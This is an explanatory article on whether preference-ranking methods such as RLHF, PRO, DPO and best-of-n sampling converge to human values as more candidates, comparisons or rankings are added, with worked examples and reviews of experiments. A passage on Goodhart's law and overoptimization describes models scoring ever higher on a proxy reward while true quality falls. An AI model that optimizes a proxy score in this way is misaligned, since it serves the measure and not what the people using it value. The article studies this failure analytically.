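# Does preference ranking converge to human values as more candidate responses are sampled?

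## How preference ranking works, and what "more candidates" can mean

Preference ranking methods shape what a language model writes by comparing its outputs. The model produces several responses to one prompt, a person or a scoring model ranks them, and developers either return the top response to the user or train the model to write more like it. The best-known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

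Developers turned to comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can recognize one. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier for both humans and models than producing a good one.

Song and colleagues, who proposed Preference Ranking Optimization in 2023, held that a model should become perfectly aligned with human preferences as the number of ranked candidates goes to infinity. Whether this is even roughly true depends on what "more candidates" means and what the ranking measures.

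### One prompt, four responses

A language model asked how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge could give many different responses. It assigns a probability to every possible response and writes one by drawing tokens (words or pieces of words) one after another. Researchers call this probability distribution a policy. The reference policy supplies the responses to be compared. In practice, it is usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025).

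Four draws from the reference policy might give these candidates:

- A: Three to four days, provided the rice went into the fridge soon after cooking.
- B: About four days.
- C: A long, friendly answer with headings and storage tips, which puts the limit at ten days.
- D: A recipe for fried rice.

An annotator, who is a person or a model standing in for one, now ranks the four responses A, C, B, D, from best to worst. C came second because its tips looked helpful and the annotator didn't know that ten days is too long.

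A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used such rankings to build its InstructGPT models. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs carry less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. Six independent either-or labels could come out in 64 ways, but four responses have only 24 possible orders. Ouyang and colleagues kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step, because scattering them through the data led to overfitting.

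Some annotation interfaces also let annotators rate how much better the preferred response is. Most developers discard this rating before training and keep only which response was preferred, according to Lambert, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

### From choices to scores

Annotators can compare only a limited set of a model's behaviors, and the survey *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) gives this as the reason for the next step, training a reward model. A reward model is usually a language model with a modified final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number. That number stands in for the true reward, the quality one actually wants, which nobody observes directly. For this reason, the reward model is also commonly called a proxy reward.

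The annotator gave an order and the reward model needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a fixed underlying score r and that choices reflect the scores with some noise:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If training ends with scores of 2 for A, 1 for C, 0.5 for B and −2 for D, the gap between A and C is 1. The formula then gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 of every 100 comparisons against C. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability.

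To train the reward model, developers adjust it so that the formula makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator preferred A to C and 1.31 if the annotator preferred C to A. Choices to which the model gave a lower probability therefore change the scores more.

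The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to whole rankings. It treats the annotator as choosing a favorite from all four responses, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, then choosing again from the remaining three, and so on. The probability of the full ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices. With the scores above, the order A, C, B, D has a probability of about 35 percent. With only two responses, Plackett-Luce is the same as Bradley-Terry. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) covers fitting a reward model both to separate pairs and to complete rankings.

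### Putting the scores to use

The simplest use is best-of-n, which draws n candidates from the reference policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. In the rice example, n is 4 and the user sees A. The model doesn't change. Lambert adds that chat products often use related techniques in their "Pro" tiers, where each answer gets extra computation.

Other methods do change the model. In rejection sampling, developers pick the top-scoring responses and fine-tune the model on them; Lambert puts the usual number of candidates at 10 to 30 or more per prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. A third group of methods, which Liu and colleagues survey, trains the model directly on ranked pairs or lists. These methods need no separate scoring step during training, though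 some still use a reward model to produce the ranking.

All of these move the model's output away from the reference policy, and researchers measure how far with the KL divergence. For a new policy P and a reference policy Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)),

where the sum runs over all responses y. It is zero when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. To get a feel for the scale, pretend that A, B, C and D are the only responses the reference policy can give, with probabilities of 10, 40, 20 and 30 percent. A policy that always answers with A then lies log(10), about 2.3 nats, from the reference.

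Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty on this distance, which keeps the model from moving arbitrarily far from the reference policy as its score increases. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution of the penalized problem, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β = 1, A rises from 10 percent to 37, B falls from 40 to 33, and D falls from 30 to 2. The new policy is only 0.46 nats from the reference policy. But C, the answer with the wrong number of days, rises from 20 percent to 27, because it scored better than most of what the reference policy writes.

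Because of the multiplication, a response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero however high its score. Best-of-n has the same limit, because it can only return responses it has drawn. Coverage is how much probability the reference policy gives to the responses that a better policy would produce, and ranking can't make up for its absence.

Researchers often compare two policies by win rate, which is how often judges prefer a response from one policy to a response from the other, with ties counting as half a win. A policy that always answers A wins 95 percent of the time against the reference policy above if the judge always ranks the responses A, C, B, D. It loses the other 5 points to ties, when the reference policy also answers A. If the judge is noisy in the way that Bradley-Terry assumes, the same policy wins only 82 percent of the time. Its responses haven't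 changed, so the win rate depends partly on the judge.

### Four numbers that can grow

"More samples" can refer to any of four quantities, and they do quite different work.

"More candidates" can mean a larger n, the number of responses the system draws before selecting one. Raising n from 4 to 400 searches more of what the reference policy can write, but it adds no information about people's preferences, because the same reward model, with the same errors, scores all 400. A larger n also takes more computation, which best-of-n repeats for every prompt.

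Ranking length is the number of candidates in one ranked list used for training. It is easy to confuse with n because both count responses to a single prompt, but ranking length affects what the model or the reward model learns during training. A longer list covers more of the range of responses to that prompt, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them is good. As Lambert stresses, the winner in preference data is only better than the alternatives in the list, and sometimes every response in the list is wrong.

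The comparison budget, M, is the number of pairwise labels used to train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues had 33,000 training prompts for theirs. If every ranking had contained four responses, that would make 198,000 pairs; with nine, it would make almost 1.2 million. M can therefore grow through longer rankings or more prompts, but the two aren't equivalent. Thirty-six pairs about rice give a reward model less information about the range of questions people ask than one pair on each of 36 topics. A larger M does make the reward model fit the annotators' choices more closely, including the choice of C over B.

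The last quantity that can vary is the number of annotators. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors but, to save money, had most comparisons labeled by only one person, so the pool of 40 did not provide 40 opinions on each pair. Several opinions on the same pair can outvote one annotator's careless mistake or reveal disagreement that a single label would hide.

Developers can increase any one of the four without changing the others, except that ranking length and M overlap. A theorem about n going to infinity doesn't establish what happens as M grows. Increasing n or M also has little bearing on whether the annotators know the relevant facts, such as how long rice keeps.

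### The chain from values to the returned response

What all this is supposed to serve is what people value. In the rice example that might be staying healthy and not wasting food. None of it enters the computation directly. A series of stand-ins connects the two ends:

values → considered preferences → annotators' judgments → reward-model scores → the response returned

Considered preferences are the choices someone would make with the relevant facts and enough time to think, while annotators' judgments are the choices they actually made on the job. Each arrow marks a step where information can be lost.

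At the last arrow, the problem may be bad luck in sampling. The reference policy writes A only one time in ten, so four draws miss it about 66 percent of the time, and even perfect scoring can't select a response that wasn't sampled. One step earlier, the reward model may have learned from thousands of other prompts that long answers with headings tend to win, so it could score C above A even though this annotator preferred A. Earlier still, the annotator ranked C above B because they didn't know a fact about food safety. Even a well-informed choice between two texts may not reflect everything the person cares about.

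Good results lower in the chain don't show that the links above are sound. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) contains an early warning about testing a model with the same group of annotators who trained it. A high rating shows that the reward model and the policy have fitted those people's evaluations, but it doesn't show whether the evaluations capture what really matters.

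Another difficulty is that scoring errors matter more as the number of candidates grows. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which is commonly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." and comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation about monetary policy. Selecting the response with the highest score makes the score a target. Among four candidates, that response is probably just a decent answer. Among 400, a few may have scores that are far too high, and a rule that always takes the maximum will pick one of them if the errors are large enough.

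Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model gets higher scores even on new prompts, but the scores no longer track what they were meant to measure.

Convergence at one link therefore doesn't guarantee convergence at the next. As n grows, best-of-n approaches the highest-scoring response that the reference policy can produce, whether or not the scores reflect human values. As M grows, a flexible enough reward model can match the annotators' choices more closely, but this doesn't correct their mistaken belief that rice keeps for ten days.

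Any convergence result therefore covers only some of the links and assumes the others hold. An analysis that assumes an error-free judge tests only the final link. Automatic checkers for code and mathematics come close to that assumption in practice, since a program can run tests or compare a final answer with the known one. Some experiments treat a large "gold" reward model as the true reward and train smaller reward models on its choices. These experiments test the step from judgments to scores but involve no people. Testing the earlier links requires real annotators, who make mistakes, are misled by persuasive answers and disagree with one another.

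## The claim that longer rankings lead to perfect alignment

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu et al., 2023) introduces PRO, a method that trains the language model directly on ranked lists of responses. It aims to provide the benefits of RLHF without the reinforcement learning, which is complex and often unstable. Most earlier methods of this kind compared two responses at a time, even when a longer ranking was available. PRO uses the whole list, and the claim about infinitely long rankings comes from the paper's explanation of why this should help.

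### From one pair to a whole list

PRO starts from the loss that developers use to train a reward model on pairs. If the preferred response has score s₁ and the other has score s₂, the loss is

−log( e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂) ).

This is the Bradley-Terry penalty from the previous section in another form. In this formula, PRO scores a response by the average log probability that the language model itself assigns to the response's tokens, rather than using a separate reward model. Reducing the loss therefore makes the language model assign a higher probability to the preferred response relative to the other one.

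With more than two candidates, the extra ones go into the denominator:

−log( e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^s_K) ),

where K is the ranking length. This version separates the best response from the rest and ignores the order of the rest. If an annotator ranked the four rice answers A, C, B, D, the model would learn that A is best but not that B is better than D. Song and colleagues therefore repeat the step. They drop the best response, treat the second as the winner among those that remain, and continue until only one is left. The full ranking loss is the sum

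−Σ log( e^s_k / (e^s_k + … + e^s_K) ), with k running from 1 to K − 1.

Suppose three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the annotator ranked them in that order. The first ranks above the other two with probability e² / (e² + e + 1), or 0.665. The second then ranks above the third with probability e / (e + 1), or 0.731. The product is 0.486, and its negative logarithm gives a loss of about 0.72. If the annotator had ranked them in the opposite order, the loss would be 3.72.

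Scores in PRO can't be positive, because the logarithm of a probability never is. But the loss depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −1, −2 and −3 would give the same loss as positive scores with the same differences. They correspond to typical token probabilities of 37, 14 and 5 percent.

The ranking loss is the negative log probability of the ranked list under the Plackett-Luce model. PRO adds an imitation term, which trains the model to write the top-ranked response, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and keeps its text fluent. It also uses "temperatures" to rescale the scores according to how far apart a reward model rates the responses, so a candidate almost as good as the top-ranked one gets a milder penalty than a terrible one.

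### The argument for infinitely long lists

Song and colleagues give two reasons to expect longer rankings to improve alignment. The first is an analogy with RLHF. They argue that reinforcement learning works because the model writes many responses during training and each one is scored, which gives it feedback on a broad sample of what it could write. A long ranked list offers similar exposure in a single training step. As the list's length goes to infinity, they wrote, the model "should continuously become perfectly aligned with human preferences".

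The second reason comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which statisticians use to merge many partial rankings of a fixed set of items, such as horses that have met in different races, into one overall ranking. The model assigns each item a number. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, so in effect it has a number for each of infinitely many items. Any real list covers only a few of these responses, but a longer list brings the data closer to the complete ranking.

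The claim has some merit. A ranking of two responses rules out one of two possible orders, while a ranking of ten rules out all but one of about 3.6 million. Song and colleagues also presented the claim as a hypothesis, then ran experiments on ranking length.

### What happened when the lists grew

They trained LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless of two responses. To make the rankings longer, they added responses from other models. They then scored the trained model's own responses from 0 to 100 with a different reward model from the one used in training. Before this training, LLaMA scored 38.94.

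The table compares PRO with three alternatives. Imitation fine-tunes the model on the top response alone. RRHF, another method from 2023, penalizes the model for each pair of responses it ranks in the wrong order. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also works on pairs, but it scores a response by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the reference policy.

| Training lists | Imitation | RRHF | DPO | PRO |
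|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates | 48.83 | 52.25 | 52.75 | 55.35 |
| Two, plus one from Alpaca | 57.66 | 55.39 | 59.27 | 58.72 |
| Two, plus one from ChatGPT | 63.83 | 63.12 | 64.10 | 67.97 |

Adding a third candidate to each list improved PRO's score, but which model the response came from mattered more than the extra length. A response from Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned relative of LLaMA, raised the score by only 3.4 points. With a ChatGPT response instead, PRO scored more than 9 points higher than with Alpaca's and nearly matched ChatGPT itself, which scored 68.48.

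Imitation ignores the order below first place, yet it also improved with the ChatGPT responses, gaining 15 points to PRO's 12.6. Most of the improvement in the bottom row therefore probably comes from learning to write like ChatGPT, which is a sensible way to improve a small model but has little to do with ranking. PRO's lead over imitation was 6.5 points with two candidates, 1.1 with Alpaca's responses added and 4.1 with ChatGPT's.

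Song and colleagues then extended the lists to four and five candidates, and the results again depended on the source of the responses. With Alpaca's responses, one extra candidate was about enough, and the second and third brought little. With ChatGPT's, the score kept rising. Variety also helped. At length four, adding one response from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker OpenAI model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca. Song and colleagues suggest that bad examples teach the model what to avoid, which imitation can't do. This supports using longer lists of varied candidates, but drawing more responses from the same model might not provide that variety.

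They also asked three people to compare PRO's responses with the ones that the dataset marks as preferred. PRO won 22.5 percent of the comparisons, tied 56.25 percent and lost 21.25 percent. Counting ties as half, its win rate was 50.6 percent, essentially a draw, which is respectable for a model of this size. When GPT-4 judged the same responses, PRO won 55 percent and lost about 41 percent. However, the model in this test had trained only on lists of two responses, so the evidence that longer lists help comes entirely from a reward model's scores.

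### What else changed with the length

The longer lists in these experiments differ from the short ones in ways that matter for the limit argument.

First, Song and colleagues had a reward model score and sort all the extended lists, because sorting thousands of them by hand would have been slow and expensive. Making a list longer therefore adds scores from the reward model but no human judgments. If the lists grew infinitely long and everything else worked perfectly, the language model would learn the reward model's order, including its errors.

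Song and colleagues also changed the objective as the rankings got longer. They gave the imitation term a weight of 0.05 × (ranking length − 1)², which is 0.05 for two candidates, 0.20 for three and 0.80 for five. The ranking loss also grows with length, but more slowly. If the model assigns all the candidates equal probability, the ranking loss is the logarithm of the number of possible orders, which is 0.7 for two candidates and 4.8 for five. At a length of 100, it is 364 and the imitation weight is 490. At a length of 1,000, the figures are about 5,900 and 49,900. As the length grows without limit, fine-tuning on the response the reward model scored highest would therefore dominate the objective. Song and colleagues presumably meant the formula only for short lists, but it means that their results can't be extrapolated to pure Plackett-Luce learning on ever longer rankings.

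Their ablations, which removed parts of the method one at a time, show how much the full ranking contributed. Without the terms after "best against the rest", the score fell from 58.72 to 58.11 on the lists with Alpaca's responses and from 67.97 to 67.75 on those with ChatGPT's, so ordering the lower places added between 0.2 and 0.6 points. Lists of three have only one such term to remove, though.

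The result that least supports the limit argument comes from the same experiments. Song and colleagues removed both the imitation term and the temperatures, leaving the plain ranking loss, which corresponds to the Plackett-Luce model. Training with this loss on two candidates gave a score of 46.17. With three candidates, the score was 43.16 when the extra response came from ChatGPT and 32.33, worse than the untrained model, when it came from Alpaca. The generated text also overlapped very little with the reference answers. Song and colleagues explain that the plain loss confuses the model by penalizing responses that are nearly as good as the winner, and that either of the removed parts can prevent this. Better-tuned settings might have improved the results, but longer lists did worse in this experiment, which is the only test of the plain loss.

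### What an endless supply of rankings would settle

Lists of three may not be a fair test of a claim about infinitely long rankings. We can instead ask what unlimited data would reveal under ideal conditions, where people rank every list themselves and choose exactly as the Plackett-Luce model assumes.

If each response has its own score, a single ranking can't determine the scores, however long it is. Any scores that decrease in the order A, C, B, D are consistent with that ranking, and widening the gaps between them always makes the ranking more likely, so no finite scores fit best. A fifth candidate adds one more observed choice but also one more unknown score. Estimating the size of a gap requires repeated rankings that sometimes disagree. If annotators prefer A to C 73 times in 100, the gap must be about 1, but if they always prefer A, we learn only that A scores higher than C.

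The other way out is to assume that responses share features, so that a comparison between two of them also carries information about others. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan analyzed this case in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that annotators rank a fixed number of responses to each prompt. They then estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, either from complete rankings or from the pairs inside them. Both estimates converge to the truth, with an error of at most roughly

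√(d / number of rankings),

so that four times as many rankings halve the error. Using complete rankings is more efficient in the long run, which supports the intuition behind PRO that cutting a list into pairs wastes information. Pairs get to the same place, though, only with more noise.

This is the closest thing to a proof that preference ranking converges, but it shows convergence as the number of rankings goes to infinity, with the length of each ranking fixed. Zhu and colleagues deliberately kept that length small because people struggle to compare many things at once, and they cite a recommendation of no more than seven options. Neither error bound shrinks as the rankings get longer. The bound for complete rankings grows with the square of the length, although they suspect that this is because the proof is loose and that longer rankings don't actually increase the error.

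The result also doesn't cover the absolute level of the scores. Rankings can never reveal it, because only the gaps between scores affect the choices. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by requiring the weights to sum to zero. For the rice answers, the data might show that A scores 1 point higher than C, but could never show whether A is good.

The more serious limit is coverage, because the proof measures error only in the directions in which the compared responses differ. If no list contained an answer that warns about reheating rice, and the features don't connect such answers to the ones people ranked, the estimated score for them could be anything. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimated score falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. The estimates can be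 accurate where there are data, while the highest one belongs to a response that the data barely cover. Their remedy is pessimism, which means marking down scores that rest on little evidence, and it makes the shortfall in their example go to zero as the data grow.

Even if rankings determined every score exactly, the model wouldn't necessarily give the best answer. Suppose PRO scored a response by the log of its total probability instead of its average log probability per token. A perfect fit would make the model write each response exactly as often as annotators would rank it first. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, it would give the best of the three answers 67 percent of the time, the second 24 percent and the worst 9 percent. Most users wouldn't want this from a model that can identify the best answer, even though it could be called perfectly aligned with preferences.

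### Whether trained models reproduce the rankings

All of this assumes that a model trained on rankings learns to reproduce them. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) tested this by measuring ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other. A range of open models trained with RLHF or DPO, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, scored below 60 percent on most of the common preference datasets, where guessing would score 50 percent.

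Some shortfall is built into the methods. Both RLHF and DPO hold the model close to the reference policy, so a strong preference in the reference policy can survive even perfect training. Chen and colleagues derived what perfect training would produce. The odds of the better response against the worse one should equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by

(α / (1 − α))^(1/β),

where α is the share of people who prefer the better response and β is again the strength of the penalty. Say the reference policy finds the worse response 1,000 times more probable, and β is 0.1. If 70 percent of people prefer the better response, the multiplier is about 4,800 and the order flips. If only 60 percent do, the multiplier is 58 and the order stays wrong.

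Chen and colleagues compared this ideal with real models on a dataset in which several people had judged each pair. Perfect training would typically have ranked well over 90 percent of the pairs correctly. The actual models ranked 53 or 54 percent correctly using log probability averaged over tokens, as PRO does, and 40 to 42 percent using the total. The second figure is below chance partly because preferred responses tend to be longer, and each extra token lowers the total. Averaging removes that length penalty, but a model doesn't generate text from averaged probabilities, so it's unclear how much the higher figure means in practice.

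Actual accuracy fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of the ideal. To find the cause, they trained three models with DPO and tracked individual pairs. In Pythia 2.8B, the model they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that started in the wrong order had flipped by the time further training would have begun to overfit.

The reason is that DPO rewards the model for raising the odds of the preferred response over the other one, compared with their odds under the reference policy. A model can do that for every pair without changing which response is more probable. In the example with odds of 1,000 to 1, the loss for the pair starts at 0.69 and must fall to 0.41 before the order flips. Odds between long responses are often far more extreme, because small differences multiply over hundreds of tokens. If two responses of 200 tokens differ by 0.25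 in average log probability per token, the loss has to fall below 0.007 before the order flips, and training normally stops long before then.

Chen and colleagues mention PRO as one of the methods meant to produce high ranking accuracy, but they didn't test it. Their explanation doesn't apply directly to PRO, because PRO's score contains no reference policy. However, their results undercut the assumption, shared by PRO and competing methods, that fitting the loss is the same as learning the ranking.

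Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are bad. They compared ranking accuracy with win rate, as judged by GPT-4, at several points in training. The two rose together at first, but once the model had moved far enough from where it started, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. Recognizing the better of two existing texts is a different skill from writing a good new one, and past that point this model improved at the first at the expense of the second.

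### Later methods, and the few tests of length

Several groups responded by training more directly on the order of the whole list. Motivated by the low accuracies, Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024) used NDCG, a measure from web search, in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*. NDCG compares a ranking with the ideal one and gives the most weight to the top places. It relies on sorting, which moves items in abrupt swaps that gradient-based training can't optimize through, so they replaced sorting with a smooth approximation. They also removed the reference policy from the score.

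Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, used the same measure and also varied the ranking length, up to eight responses ordered by a reward model. Lists of more than two clearly beat pairs, and many of the methods they tried did best at eight, the longest length available. Of the experiments here, this is the most favorable to Song and colleagues' claim.

Their other comparisons show that nearly all of the gain from the longer list came from having more losing responses to compare with the winner. They trained Mistral-7B, an open model, in several ways on the same lists of eight responses and measured how often a separate preference model favored its responses over those of the model before preference training. Using only the best and worst response of each list gave a win rate of 72 percent. Comparing the best with each of the other seven gave 84 percent. Using all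 28 pairs gave 85 percent, and the Plackett-Luce loss on the complete ranking gave 84 percent. These results agree with PRO's ablation, where the order of the lower places hardly mattered.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the model's win rate fell as their smooth approximation got closer to the true measure, which means that training can follow the ranking too closely. They suggest that many lists contain several good responses with almost equal scores, and that forcing these into a strict order makes some of them less probable for no good reason.

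In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) ran the clearest test of length. They separated the number of candidates in the list from how far down the ranking goes, which PRO had combined. From a list of five, for example, a judge might pick only the best, rank the top two, or rank all five. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a loss that depends only on the order of the responses, not the size of the gaps between them. The table gives the trained model's win rates against reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of 805 questions. The last column uses the benchmark's own adjustment for judges' tendency to favor longer answers.

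| Candidates | Part of the ranking used | Win rate (%) | Adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Complete | 48.7 | 39.3 |
| 3 | Best only | 50.5 | 40.3 |
| 3 | Complete | 49.7 | 39.6 |
| 5 | Best only | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| 5 | Best two | 53.0 | 42.0 |
| 5 | Best three | 52.6 | 41.1 |
| 5 | Complete | 51.1 | 39.9 |

The unadjusted win rate rises by up to 4.3 points between two candidates and five. The standard error of each figure is about 1.7 points, so even the largest difference is only moderately convincing. Using the ranking down to second place helps, but going further does not. With five candidates, using the complete ranking does no better than marking only the best response. Adjusting for length removes most of this pattern. Five candidates with only the best one marked then do no better than two, which suggests that some of the apparent gain came from longer answers.

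Tang and Feng suspect that deeper rankings add noise and burden annotators because the lower places are harder to tell apart. Annotator burden can't be the cause here, because a reward model produced all the rankings. Noise could be the cause if the reward model's scores are less reliable for responses in the middle and at the bottom. They conclude that moderately short lists are the best compromise, partly because training time grows with the number of candidates, from 2.3 hours for two to 3.5 hours for five.

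The choice of loss made a bigger difference than the length of the list. On pairs alone, replacing DPO with Tang and Feng's order-based loss raised the unadjusted win rate from 40.2 to 48.7 percent, about twice the gain from adding three candidates. Adjusting for length again removes the advantage, and DPO comes out slightly ahead. In the same comparison, RRHF raised the unadjusted win rate only from 24.4 percent before training to 25.4 percent.

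The two studies disagree on whether DPO benefits from more pairs from the same list. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO worked much better with all the pairs from a list than with a single pair. When Tang and Feng trained DPO on all the pairs implied by the best two of five responses, it did worse than ordinary DPO on all four of their measures. Part of the reason may be that Tang and Feng started from a model that had already had preference training, while Zhao and colleagues started from one that hadn't. In any case, one can't assume that extra comparisons from the same list will help.

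*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) introduces the most recent of these methods. The method treats responses near the top of the lists as samples from one distribution and those near the bottom as samples from another, and trains the model to tell the two apart. Haldar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model would give the responses probabilities in the correct order if the reference policy gives every ranked response some probability and β is small enough for what the model learns to outweigh the reference policy's bias. The second condition is the obstacle that Chen and colleagues had identified, and the paper adds an exact threshold. If the reference policy favors the lower-ranked of two adjacent responses by 1,000 to 1 and the learned gap between them is 0.5, β has to be below about 0.07, which is lower than the 0.1 that Haldar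 and colleagues used in training.

Haldar and colleagues also made the rankings easier to learn. Five model configurations of different strength answered the same prompts, and a reward model scored the answers. The researchers kept only the 2,279 of 3,854 lists that had no ties or near-ties. The weakest configuration had come last about 80 percent of the time, so part of the order was fairly easy to guess.

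Under these conditions, longer lists helped. As the ranking length increased, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, got better at both ordering the responses and identifying the best one. Learning from complete rankings was also slightly better than learning from pairs, as the theory of Zhu and colleagues would suggest. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation with the correct order was 0.439 before training, 0.448 after DPO on pairs, 0.453 after training on complete rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss, and 0.486 with the new method.

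None of these models came close to reproducing the rankings. Before training, the 7B model ordered 68 percent of the pairs correctly, and the best method raised this to 70 percent. It got all five places right in about 5 percent of the lists, compared with 0.8 percent for random guessing. The 1.5B model never exceeded 57 percent of pairs or 3 percent of complete lists.

The 1.5B model's responses still improved a great deal. In the version with the highest win rate, GPT-4.1 mini preferred them to the untrained model's responses 81 percent of the time, although this version ordered only 55 percent of the pairs correctly. Another version ordered slightly more pairs correctly, 57 percent, but won only 70 percent of the time. Training on rankings improved these models without teaching them the rankings, so the benefit of a longer list isn't evidence that the model is converging to the order in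 it. The longest list in these experiments also contained only eight responses, which is far from the limit that Song and colleagues had in mind.

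## Best-of-n with a judge that never errs

Best-of-n involves no training, so it is a cleaner test of the idea that more candidates lead to perfect alignment. Suppose the reward model ranks any set of responses exactly by their true reward. The only remaining source of error is then chance in which responses are sampled, and we can work out the effect of a larger n with basic probability.

### The best of n draws

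A response at the 90th percentile is better than 90 percent of what the reference policy writes. If the policy has so many possible responses that ties are rare, a single draw falls below percentile u, written as a fraction, with probability u. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Similarly, if one draw has a reward of at most r with probability F(r), the selected response has a reward of at most r with probability F(r)ⁿ. With 16 candidates, the chance that the best one is worse than the median is 1 in 65,536.

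*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a short argument for the win rate of best-of-n against the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy generates n + 1 responses. Best-of-n picks the best of the first n, and the last is its opponent. Without ties, each response is equally likely to be the best of all n + 1, and best-of-n loses only if the opponent is the best. Its win rate is therefore n/(n + 1). Ties move the win rate toward one half, so n/(n + 1) is then only an upper bound.

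Best-of-n also can't make any response more than n times as likely as before, because it can only return a response it has drawn, and the chance that a given response appears among n draws is at most n times its chance in one draw. Only responses near the very top come close to this limit. According to a formula in Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, a response at percentile u becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. With n = 4, the top response becomes four times as likely and the median response half as likely.

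In the rice example, a judge that never errs would rank the answers A, B, D, C, because a useless recipe is better than advice that could make someone ill. The reference policy generates them with probabilities of 10, 40, 30 and 20 percent, in that order. Best-of-4 returns A 34 percent of the time, B 59 percent, D 6 percent and C 0.2 percent. A's share rises to 81 percent with 16 candidates and 99.9 percent with 64, so in this example, sampling more candidates does lead to the best answer.

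### What the gain costs in KL divergence

The cap already limits how far best-of-n can move from the reference policy. If no response becomes more than n times as likely, the KL divergence can't exceed log n. Averaging the logarithm of n·uⁿ⁻¹ over the responses that best-of-n returns gives the exact figure when there are no repeats:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Percentiles don't show how much the true reward rises, because they don't measure how much better the top responses are. Mroueh (2024) found in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the tail of the reward distribution under the reference policy limits the improvement. If nearly all of the policy's responses are about equally good, picking the best one raises the reward only slightly. The last column of the table gives the expected reward of the selected response, in standard deviations above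 the reference policy's average, assuming that rewards are normally distributed.

| n | Win rate (%) | KL divergence (nats) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 94.1 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 98.5 | 3.17 | 2.34 |
| 1,024 | 99.9 | 5.93 | 3.25 |

For large n, the expected reward grows like √(2 log n), although this approximation is still too high at n = 1,024, where it gives 3.72. The growth never stops, but it becomes so slow that reaching five standard deviations would take roughly two million candidates. The win rate flattens even sooner. Between 64 and 1,024 candidates, it rises by only 1.4 points while the expected reward rises by 0.9 standard deviations, so the win rate against a weak opponent is a poor measure of progress.

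Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers, each half the time. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better answer almost every time, so its divergence from the original model approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. For the rice answers, the true divergence at n = 4 is 0.55 nats instead of the formula's 0.64, and it can never exceed 2.3.

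The formula is accurate when the candidates are unlikely to include the same response twice. This is usually true of long, open-ended answers but not of short factual ones. When Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, an open Google model, on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at about 20 candidates. Published comparisons that relied on it overstated how far best-of-n moves responses from the original model's distribution.

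### What best-of-n converges to

If the best response that the reference policy can write has probability p, a perfect judge returns it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This goes to one as n grows, if p is above zero. Best-of-n therefore converges to the best response the reference policy can produce, which may be far from the best conceivable response.

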